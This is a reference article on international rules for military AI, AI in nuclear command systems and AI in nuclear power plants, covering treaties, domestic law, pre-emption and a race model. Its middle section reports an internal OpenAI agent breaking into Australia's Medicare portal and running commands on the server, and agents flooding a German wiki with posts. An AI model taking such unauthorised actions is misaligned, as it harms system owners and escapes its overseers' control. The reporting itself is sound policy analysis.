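# International coordination on AI standards: limits on military AI, nuclear command and nuclear power plants

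## What is being coordinated, and the kinds of rule available

International coordination on AI standards is the effort by governments to agree on common limits for what artificial intelligence (AI) may do, and on ways to check that everyone keeps to them. The most dangerous uses under discussion are weapons that choose their own targets, AI inside the command systems of nuclear weapons, and AI connected to nuclear power plants. Laws not written specifically for AI already cover much of this. The laws of war apply to a weapon whether or not it contains software, and countries with reactors license and inspect them. But no treaty yet sets limits specifically on AI in any of the three areas, and governments disagree about whether one should.

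### AI systems and AI agents

Most of the recent concern is about general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, uses that term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as a chatbot that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions. Such a chatbot runs on a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed the network enormous quantities of text, code and images and have it predict the next piece, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. Further rounds of training reward the answers that people or automatic tests rate well. Developers don't write the rules that produce a model's answers, so they learn what a new model can do largely by testing it, and they find it hard to guarantee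 how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

A lot of the AI in weapons and power stations is much simpler than this. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in 2025 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, gives a range of examples. They run from a simple line-fitting formula that predicts a plant's heat losses from the temperature of its cooling water to deep neural networks that extract facts from documents. A rule against "AI in reactors" would have to specify which of these it covers.

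A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an AI agent, a developer connects it to software that carries out the commands it writes, such as opening a web page, running code or changing a file. The software returns the result of each command, and the model uses it to write the next one, until the model finishes the task or something stops it. An AI agent is therefore an AI system that pursues a goal through many such steps without a person approving each one. Its commands are the same ones that human users and administrators type, so an agent on a network can do whatever its account allows, and more if it comes across a security flaw. It works at machine speed, and its operator can run many copies at once. Agents are becoming more autonomous, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), a summary of Bengio's report by the German research institute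 DFKI.

### Existential risk and its main routes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Most disasters, even terrible ones, are far less severe. The debate over international rules covers three ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

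One route is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that the people responsible for them did not intend, and those people can no longer stop them. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, in an essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, rates the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak on present evidence and recommends that institutions keep monitoring the capabilities that could make them possible. The two positions conflict only in part, because Wang was writing about systems far beyond any that researchers can now test, and evidence from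 today's agents can't settle what those systems would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may fix bad rules in place if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

The second route is war. AI could start a war, or escalate an existing one to nuclear use, even if nobody hands a launch decision to a machine. According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and strategy, software that suggests courses of action may favour escalation, and some language models have been more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. Software that sifts intelligence or early-warning data may also invent or distort a threat. The essay claims that in the spring of 2026, while American forces were carrying out an operation against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close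 to war because of a false intelligence report that AI had produced. Simulated crises are weak evidence about real leaders, and one near miss is hard to judge from outside. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or prolong a war. Specialists also dispute whether even a large nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, although it comes closer than anything else on this list that armies could already do.

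The third route runs through critical infrastructure such as power grids, water supplies and nuclear plants. Hackers have already broken into nuclear plants, as Fuming Jiang, a senior IAEA safety and security official, acknowledges in NDTV's *'Nuclear Plants Were Hacked, Working To Prevent It'*. At India's Kudankulam plant in 2019, intruders got into the administrative network but not the operational technology, the computers and controllers that run the physical equipment, because the plant kept the two separate. An AI agent could make such attacks cheaper, and an AI tool that needs data from both systems could give the plant's owner a reason to connect them. A severe accident at one reactor would be a regional disaster, far short of an existential one. An existential disaster by this route would require many failures at once, or an accident that set off a war.

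### The three objects of regulation

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. A rule on autonomous weapons and a rule on military AI would therefore cover different things.

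Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures through which leaders order and control the use of nuclear weapons. AI is more likely to be used in the stages before launch than to launch a missile on its own. These earlier uses include early warning, intelligence analysis and decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person who decides. Public discussion tends to start with autonomous launch. Governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, according to Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, but they have made no formal commitments to renounce it.

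The sensitive part of a nuclear power plant is its safety system, the equipment that must work to shut down the reactor, cool it or contain its radioactivity. Most proposed uses of AI in plants are still at the pilot stage, and many don't involve safety systems, such as helping inspectors look for flaws or staff search old maintenance records. The IAEA publication sorts these uses with a scale borrowed from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At level 0 a plant uses no AI, at levels 1 and 2 AI helps a human decide, at level 3 AI decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides with no human intervention.

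The three belong together because a machine's error in any of them could do irreversible harm across a border before anyone could correct it, and because the limit proposed for each is some version of keeping a person in charge. They differ mostly in who would have to follow the rule. Autonomous weapons are spreading to many armies and could reach armed groups, which makes any limit hard to police. NC3 concerns nine nuclear-armed states and is among their most closely guarded secrets. Nuclear plants are civilian, national regulators already inspect them, and an international agency publishes standards for them.

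### Kinds of international rule

A treaty is a written agreement under international law that binds only the states that join it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, bars its parties from putting nuclear weapons into orbit. 75 states have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has, so it binds only countries without nuclear weapons. Treaties can also expire. New START, which capped the strategic nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, ended in February 2026 with no successor.

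The consequences of a breach depend on the treaty's terms and on what the other parties are willing to do. Under general treaty law, those parties may suspend their own obligations if the violation is serious enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further than most treaties by having its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The inspectorate verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared production facilities, but its head concluded in September 2024 that Syria's declaration was neither accurate nor complete. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* records that the General Assembly then condemned the use of chemical weapons in Syria and elsewhere by 161 votes to 9. Inspections, a finding and a condemnation are about the most that a breach leads to by itself, and sanctions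 or force need a separate decision by governments.

A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980, contains few prohibitions itself; most are in its protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons. A state that joins the convention must accept a minimum number of protocols but can choose which ones, and each protocol binds only the states that accepted it. The CCW has no inspectorate, so a suspected breach leads to diplomatic complaint or possibly to prosecution of the soldiers involved. Many governments want a protocol on autonomous weapons, but agreeing on one is difficult because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and any single country can block a text (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

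The General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one vote and none has a veto, can act without consensus. Its resolutions to states are recommendations that do not legally bind even the governments that vote for them, so a state that ignores one breaks no law and faces only criticism. A resolution can, however, start work within the UN itself. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted one on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and that vote was enough to convene informal exchanges among states in Geneva (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Resolution 80/23, from the same session, calls for human control over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. Such large majorities show what most governments would accept, which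 is useful to know before a negotiation.

Governments can also make a political declaration, a public commitment that is not legally binding. Its force depends on those governments wanting to be believed. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, and the Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the point. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. A leader's successor may drop such a commitment without explaining why. The understanding on military AI that Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is looser still, and appears in no written statement from either government.

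A technical standard, unlike any of these, is a document in which experts set down how to design, build, test or operate something. The IAEA's safety standards, the main example here, contain principles, requirements and recommendations for protecting people from radiation. They do not by themselves bind member states in running their own reactors, but they become compulsory when a national regulator writes them into its rules or into a plant's licence. A breach is then a matter of domestic law, and the operator, not the state, faces the consequences, which can include losing the licence. Guidance carries less weight than the standards. The IAEA publication on AI represents experts' opinions, not a consensus of member states, and it leaves the safety and security of AI to a later document. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*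 describes a joint project of national regulators that aims at shared methods and vocabulary and likewise creates no obligations.

A treaty might oblige its parties to keep AI out of reactor safety systems. A standard would tell an engineer how to show that a given component is separate from the safety system, which tests to run, and what records to keep. A treaty on a technical subject usually needs such standards so that others can check whether its parties have complied. For AI, some of the methods needed for those checks do not exist yet. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators wrote in a joint report that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", as quoted in FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use*. Perry World House argues that AI's commercial origins help, because many of its standards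 and testing practices are already partly public and rival governments can refer to them in an agreement without exposing classified programmes.

Confidence-building measures are the least demanding kind of rule. They are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lower the chance of one rival misreading another. The model is the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures bind only the participants, and only for as long as they wish to take part. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this type, and the other participants could not compel it to continue. War on the Rocks adds that such a departure can itself be a warning that something has changed. The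 channel for "SI incidents" that the United States and China agreed to form in September 2026 is also a confidence-building measure. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI in general.

### Where matters stood in early December 2026

- Autonomous weapons, 21 November 2026: the CCW review conference in Geneva gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.
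- NC3, 4 December 2026: the 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, at a conference that all nine boycotted, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.
- Nuclear power plants, 30 November to 4 December 2026: the programme for the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations* in Vienna listed the safety classification of AI, and standards for it, as topics for discussion.

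## Why one country's or one state's rules may not contain the risk

The obvious alternative to an international agreement is for each country, or each American state, to pass strict laws of its own. A government can do that without waiting for a rival's consent. The argument that such laws can't contain an existential risk has four premises:

1. Harm from an AI catastrophe would cross borders.
2. A law binds only within the jurisdiction of the government that made it.
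3. In a competition, restraint costs whoever practises it.
4. The least restrained developer therefore sets the risk for everyone.

If these premises are right, a country with excellent laws is still exposed to a catastrophe that starts elsewhere. But the premises are not equally strong. The last one follows less directly from the others than it seems to, because a rival may change its behaviour when it learns that a competitor has slowed down.

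### Harm that crosses borders

An existential catastrophe crosses borders by definition. Whether a smaller disaster does depends on the technology. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some Welsh farms, more than 2,000 kilometres away, until 2012. By contrast, an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle mostly harms people in the war where an army is using it, and the law of that army's country can deal with at least some of the consequences.

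AI agents can also carry harm across borders while doing ordinary tasks. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence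 that it had reached patient records.

Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, and on 10 September emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents took actions that nobody intended.

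Another case came to light in Germany when researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode publicly.

The damage in both cases was small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is good evidence that an agent can cause problems across a border, but not of how bad those problems could be. Human hackers have crossed borders for decades, and some have done far more harm. But governments deter human hackers, as far as they can, by threatening people who mean to break in. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted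 this intrusion, and the company's staff didn't know about it for weeks. Threats work less well against an attack nobody ordered, so the precautions have to be in place where the developer runs the agent, which in this case was outside Australia's control.

### How far a domestic law reaches

Australia, like many countries, applies some of its criminal law to acts abroad that have effects at home, so it has some power over foreign companies. The Medicare case was difficult partly because Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. That person is hard to identify when an AI agent chose the method. Several experts still called for a prosecution. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety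 standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary of the news coverage.

The government has since promised a new AI safety regulator, mandatory safety rules and rapid notification of incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Under such an offence, a company would commit a crime if it developed a model that did harm and hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. This could work against OpenAI, which has customers in Australia and sent Kwon from the United States to answer questions in Sydney. It would have little effect on a developer with no business, staff or assets in Australia, and none on a foreign army. The second premise is therefore about right on what a government can enforce,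 but too strong on what its laws can claim to cover.

American state laws have an even narrower reach. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs use. The largest of these companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, and the model contributes in one of several listed ways. It expressly excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois SB 315 also place their duties on developers. None of the three limits what the armed forces do with a model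 once they have it. A state couldn't impose such a limit, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme and keeps states from regulating the federal government's own operations.

The reason states cannot set safety rules for nuclear plants is different. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed California to refuse new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste, because California's stated concern was cost. The Court also held that the federal government had taken over the whole field of radiological safety, apart from limited powers Congress had expressly given the states. So a state might refuse a reactor on economic grounds, but it could not, for the sake of radiological safety, require a human operator to approve every action of an AI system inside one. Only Congress and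 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make that rule for American reactors.

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, also excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them (Article 2(3)). The Act still covers the civilian use of a product sold to both armies and hospitals, and it covers a military system later used for civilian work. But it does not cover software built only to select targets or to sort early-warning data for a nuclear force. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so France, the only nuclear-armed member, would have to set any limits on AI in its own NC3.

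### Federal pre-emption in the United States

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, could weaken even the existing state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration then tried other means. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed statement that a state law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State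 AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

A binding national rule would have to come from Congress, where the leading proposal has become more favourable to state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would have suspended state rules for three years. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. It would bar states from adding duties on those developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after Democrats won majorities in both houses, Trahan published an outline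 that would instead let states keep laws stricter than the federal one and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new Congress meets in January 2027. As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally overrides state AI laws.

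At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argued for one national standard because differing state rules burden firms that operate everywhere. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted states to keep matters such as child safety and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both positions. Fiefia's proposal applies the first two premises within one country, and by the same reasoning, risks that cross national borders would be handled at a level above Congress. The dispute over pre-emption will settle how strict American rules for developers are, but it won't extend those rules to developers in other countries.

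### The price of restraint

The Pentagon wanted to use the Claude models, made by the American company Anthropic, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* explains. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 3 March 2026 by declaring the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic sued over both designations.

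The courts split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down the one made under a defence procurement law, and also found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The procurement law is about an adversary who might compromise a system, while the Act covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that it required no hostile intent.

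The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse requests in the middle of an operation and cost lives, and the majority found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malice (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not to its public advocacy. That finding favoured the government in court, but it also closely fits the third premise, because it makes the refusal the cause of the exclusion.

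The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely and counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive.

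Anthropic claims that its restraint cost it billions of dollars in lost business and harmed its reputation, but no court has assessed the figure. It also raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), so losing a large customer hardly threatened its survival. The form of the limit matters more here than the sum. One supplier wanted the limit in its own contract, and it lasted only until the buyer decided to do without that supplier. If Congress had written the same limit into law for every supplier, no company would have lost military business to a less scrupulous one by keeping it. A country that restrains only its own army is in much the same position as Anthropic was.

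States also face political and legal pressure when they try to restrict AI. A Utah bill by Fiefia would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House told the majority leader there in a letter that it considered the bill "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law while it faced suits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. However, this pressure came from Washington for political reasons, not from a race between states. Its effects can also reverse, as when Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary four months after the letter, with almost 70% of the vote.

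### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a mathematical version of the claim that the least restrained developer sets the risk. It models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − *s*. The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

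Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. The equilibrium, meaning the choice from which no team gains by departing alone, is then

*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

where μ is the maximum capability, *n* the number of teams and *e* the enmity. When the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

The simplest case, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, shows where this comes from. Suppose all the teams choose the same *s*, and one of them then cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*, and a win ends well with probability *s*, so it gains *d* × *s*. But it would already have won 1/*n* of the races, and those wins are now less safe by *d*, so it loses *d*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 1/*n*. Two teams therefore choose 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk. Each team is acting sensibly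 given what the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone chose full safety.

Suppose a law binds one of two teams to full safety, and its rival knows this. The paper does not include this case, so the figures here are this reference's own calculation. If the rival chooses safety *s*, the bound team wins only if its capability is higher by more than 1 − *s*, which has probability *s*²/2. The rival's chance of winning without a disaster is therefore *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is the square root of 2/3, or about 0.82. At that level, the rival wins two races in three and 18% of those wins end in disaster, so the overall chance of disaster is about 12%. The table compares this with three other cases for two teams at enmity 1, two of them also calculated here from the same assumptions.

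| Situation | Safety levels (team A, team B) | A wins safely | B wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team bound | 0.5, 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A bound, B knows it | 1, 0.82 | 33% | 54% | 12% |
| A bound, B doesn't know or believe it | 1, 0.5 | 12.5% | 44% | 44% |
| Both bound | 1, 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In this model, a rule that binds only one team can cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 12%. Most of that drop comes from the unbound team, B, which has less reason to cut corners when its competitor is slower. The fourth premise is therefore partly wrong. B does account for all the remaining risk, but it doesn't go on behaving as it did before.

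Whether a government would accept the rule depends on what it wants. The rule lowers Team A's chance of winning from a half to a third but raises its chance of winning safely from 25% to 33%, so a government that cared only about its own safe victory should accept. However, B's chance of a safe win more than doubles, which puts B 21 percentage points ahead when the two sides had been level. Rivals in an arms race usually judge themselves against each other, which is a good reason to expect them to refuse.

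A one-sided promise is worth much more if the other side can check it. If B doesn't believe that A has bound itself and keeps its own safety level at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls only to 44%, and A wins one race in eight. A also has a motive to cheat, because once B has settled at 0.82, A could secretly lower its own safety level to about 0.70 and raise its chance of a safe win from 33% to about 43%.

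Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the risk in their model grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to gamble on safety. Openness about precautions and openness about capabilities can therefore have opposite effects, which complicates any scheme of mutual inspection. Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. In the two-team case, halving enmity leads both teams to choose full safety without any rule.

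These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner and no second chance, and it represents safety as one number that can rise only if speed falls. Real developers release a series of models and learn from each other's accidents, and customers may prefer a safer product. The model is useful for showing the direction of the effects. It supports both the conclusion that unilateral rules reduce the danger and the conclusion that mutual rules reduce it more, although people often treat the two as rivals.

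### What domestic rules can still achieve

One objection to the four-premise argument is that only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, have the money and equipment to train models above 10^26 operations. Several of the American ones are in California. Two national laws, or even one with a wide reach, could then cover much of frontier development without a universal treaty. In the model, teams are also safer when there are fewer of them.

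The small number of leading AI companies is a strong argument that one jurisdiction's rules could limit the risk of losing control of frontier models, but it has two limits. First, this concentration may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls over time, and a company can't take back a model's weights once it publishes them. Second, the argument is much weaker for weapons. Many armies can build autonomous drones because these don't need a frontier model. Only nine states have nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, but each controls its own and none can legislate for another. A law passed in Sacramento or Brussels is therefore poorly placed to limit the risk from either.

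A large market's rules can also spread beyond its borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect": companies that want to sell in the EU often find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But a firm can stay out of that market, as Meta did in 2024 when it held back a model from Europe because of regulatory uncertainty. Armies don't need access to the EU market to use their own weapons. Product rules also apply late, when a model is sold. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could dispute whether the exemption covers an agent that acts on the live internet.

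Treaties also take effect through domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each party to make what it bans a crime under national law, because the inspectorate in The Hague has no power of arrest. An agreement on AI would likewise need each country to have a regulator that can demand records, an offence to charge people with, and engineers who can test a system. Countries that set these up now will have them ready if a treaty is agreed. Australia's proposed regulator, which is to have models independently checked, is an early example.

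Unilateral restraint has sometimes preceded an international agreement. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without asking anything in return, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union joined the convention, which had no inspectors to check compliance, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

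## What "human control" of a military AI system means

Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in Beijing that countries broadly accept that humans must keep control over the use of force, but that a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now, the South China Morning Post reported. Countries can agree on this partly because the wording is vague. Officials use "human in the loop", "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "human responsibility" almost interchangeably, but these terms would permit very different weapons. *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) describes the same problem among the American services and agencies.

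### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the series of decisions in an attack, from finding and identifying a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, the weapon can't attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats the first type as roughly what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous and the second as closest to its "operator-supervised" category.

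Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's role but not what that person knows or has time to do. An officer who studies live video for an hour and one who presses "approve" after a second are both in the loop. A weapon can also change category in flight when it loses its radio link. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a June 2026 report, based on a drone developer's account, that ten Ukrainian drones cut off from their operators used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. A second case rests on indirect physical evidence. After a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July, investigators found a processor and cameras in the wreck but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that no human had guided it.

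### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It chose the word "meaningful" to exclude cases where a person only presses a button. The phrase broadly means that people are involved enough to understand, direct and stop a use of force, but states have not agreed on an exact definition.

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has one of the more precise versions. American experts in an unofficial US-China dialogue compiled it, borrowing the definition from a primer by the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It has three parts:

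- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, well enough for effective control.

Requiring an "informed, conscious decision" would rule out approval without information. It wouldn't necessarily require a person to approve each shot, because the decision could be to switch a weapon on.

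The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in 2018. First, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the facts around it. Second, its effects must be traceable to at least one person who understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it. A weapon that nobody is watching could in principle meet both conditions. Critics of autonomous weapons usually want more than this because they doubt anyone can build a machine that reliably responds to moral reasons.

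### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States avoids the word "control" in its main policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, American officials explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander could meet this requirement by choosing the area, the hour and the type of target, then letting the weapon select and attack individual targets.

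The directive's main restraint is that senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A weapon must also complete its engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions. The policy covers only weapon systems, and excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. Software that produces a list of people to bomb isn't itself a weapon, so it appears to fall outside the directive, although the laws of war still apply to whoever acts on the list.

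The directive may change soon. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. According to Senator Gallego's office, the memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would limit the dangers of any revision that shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide to American policy.

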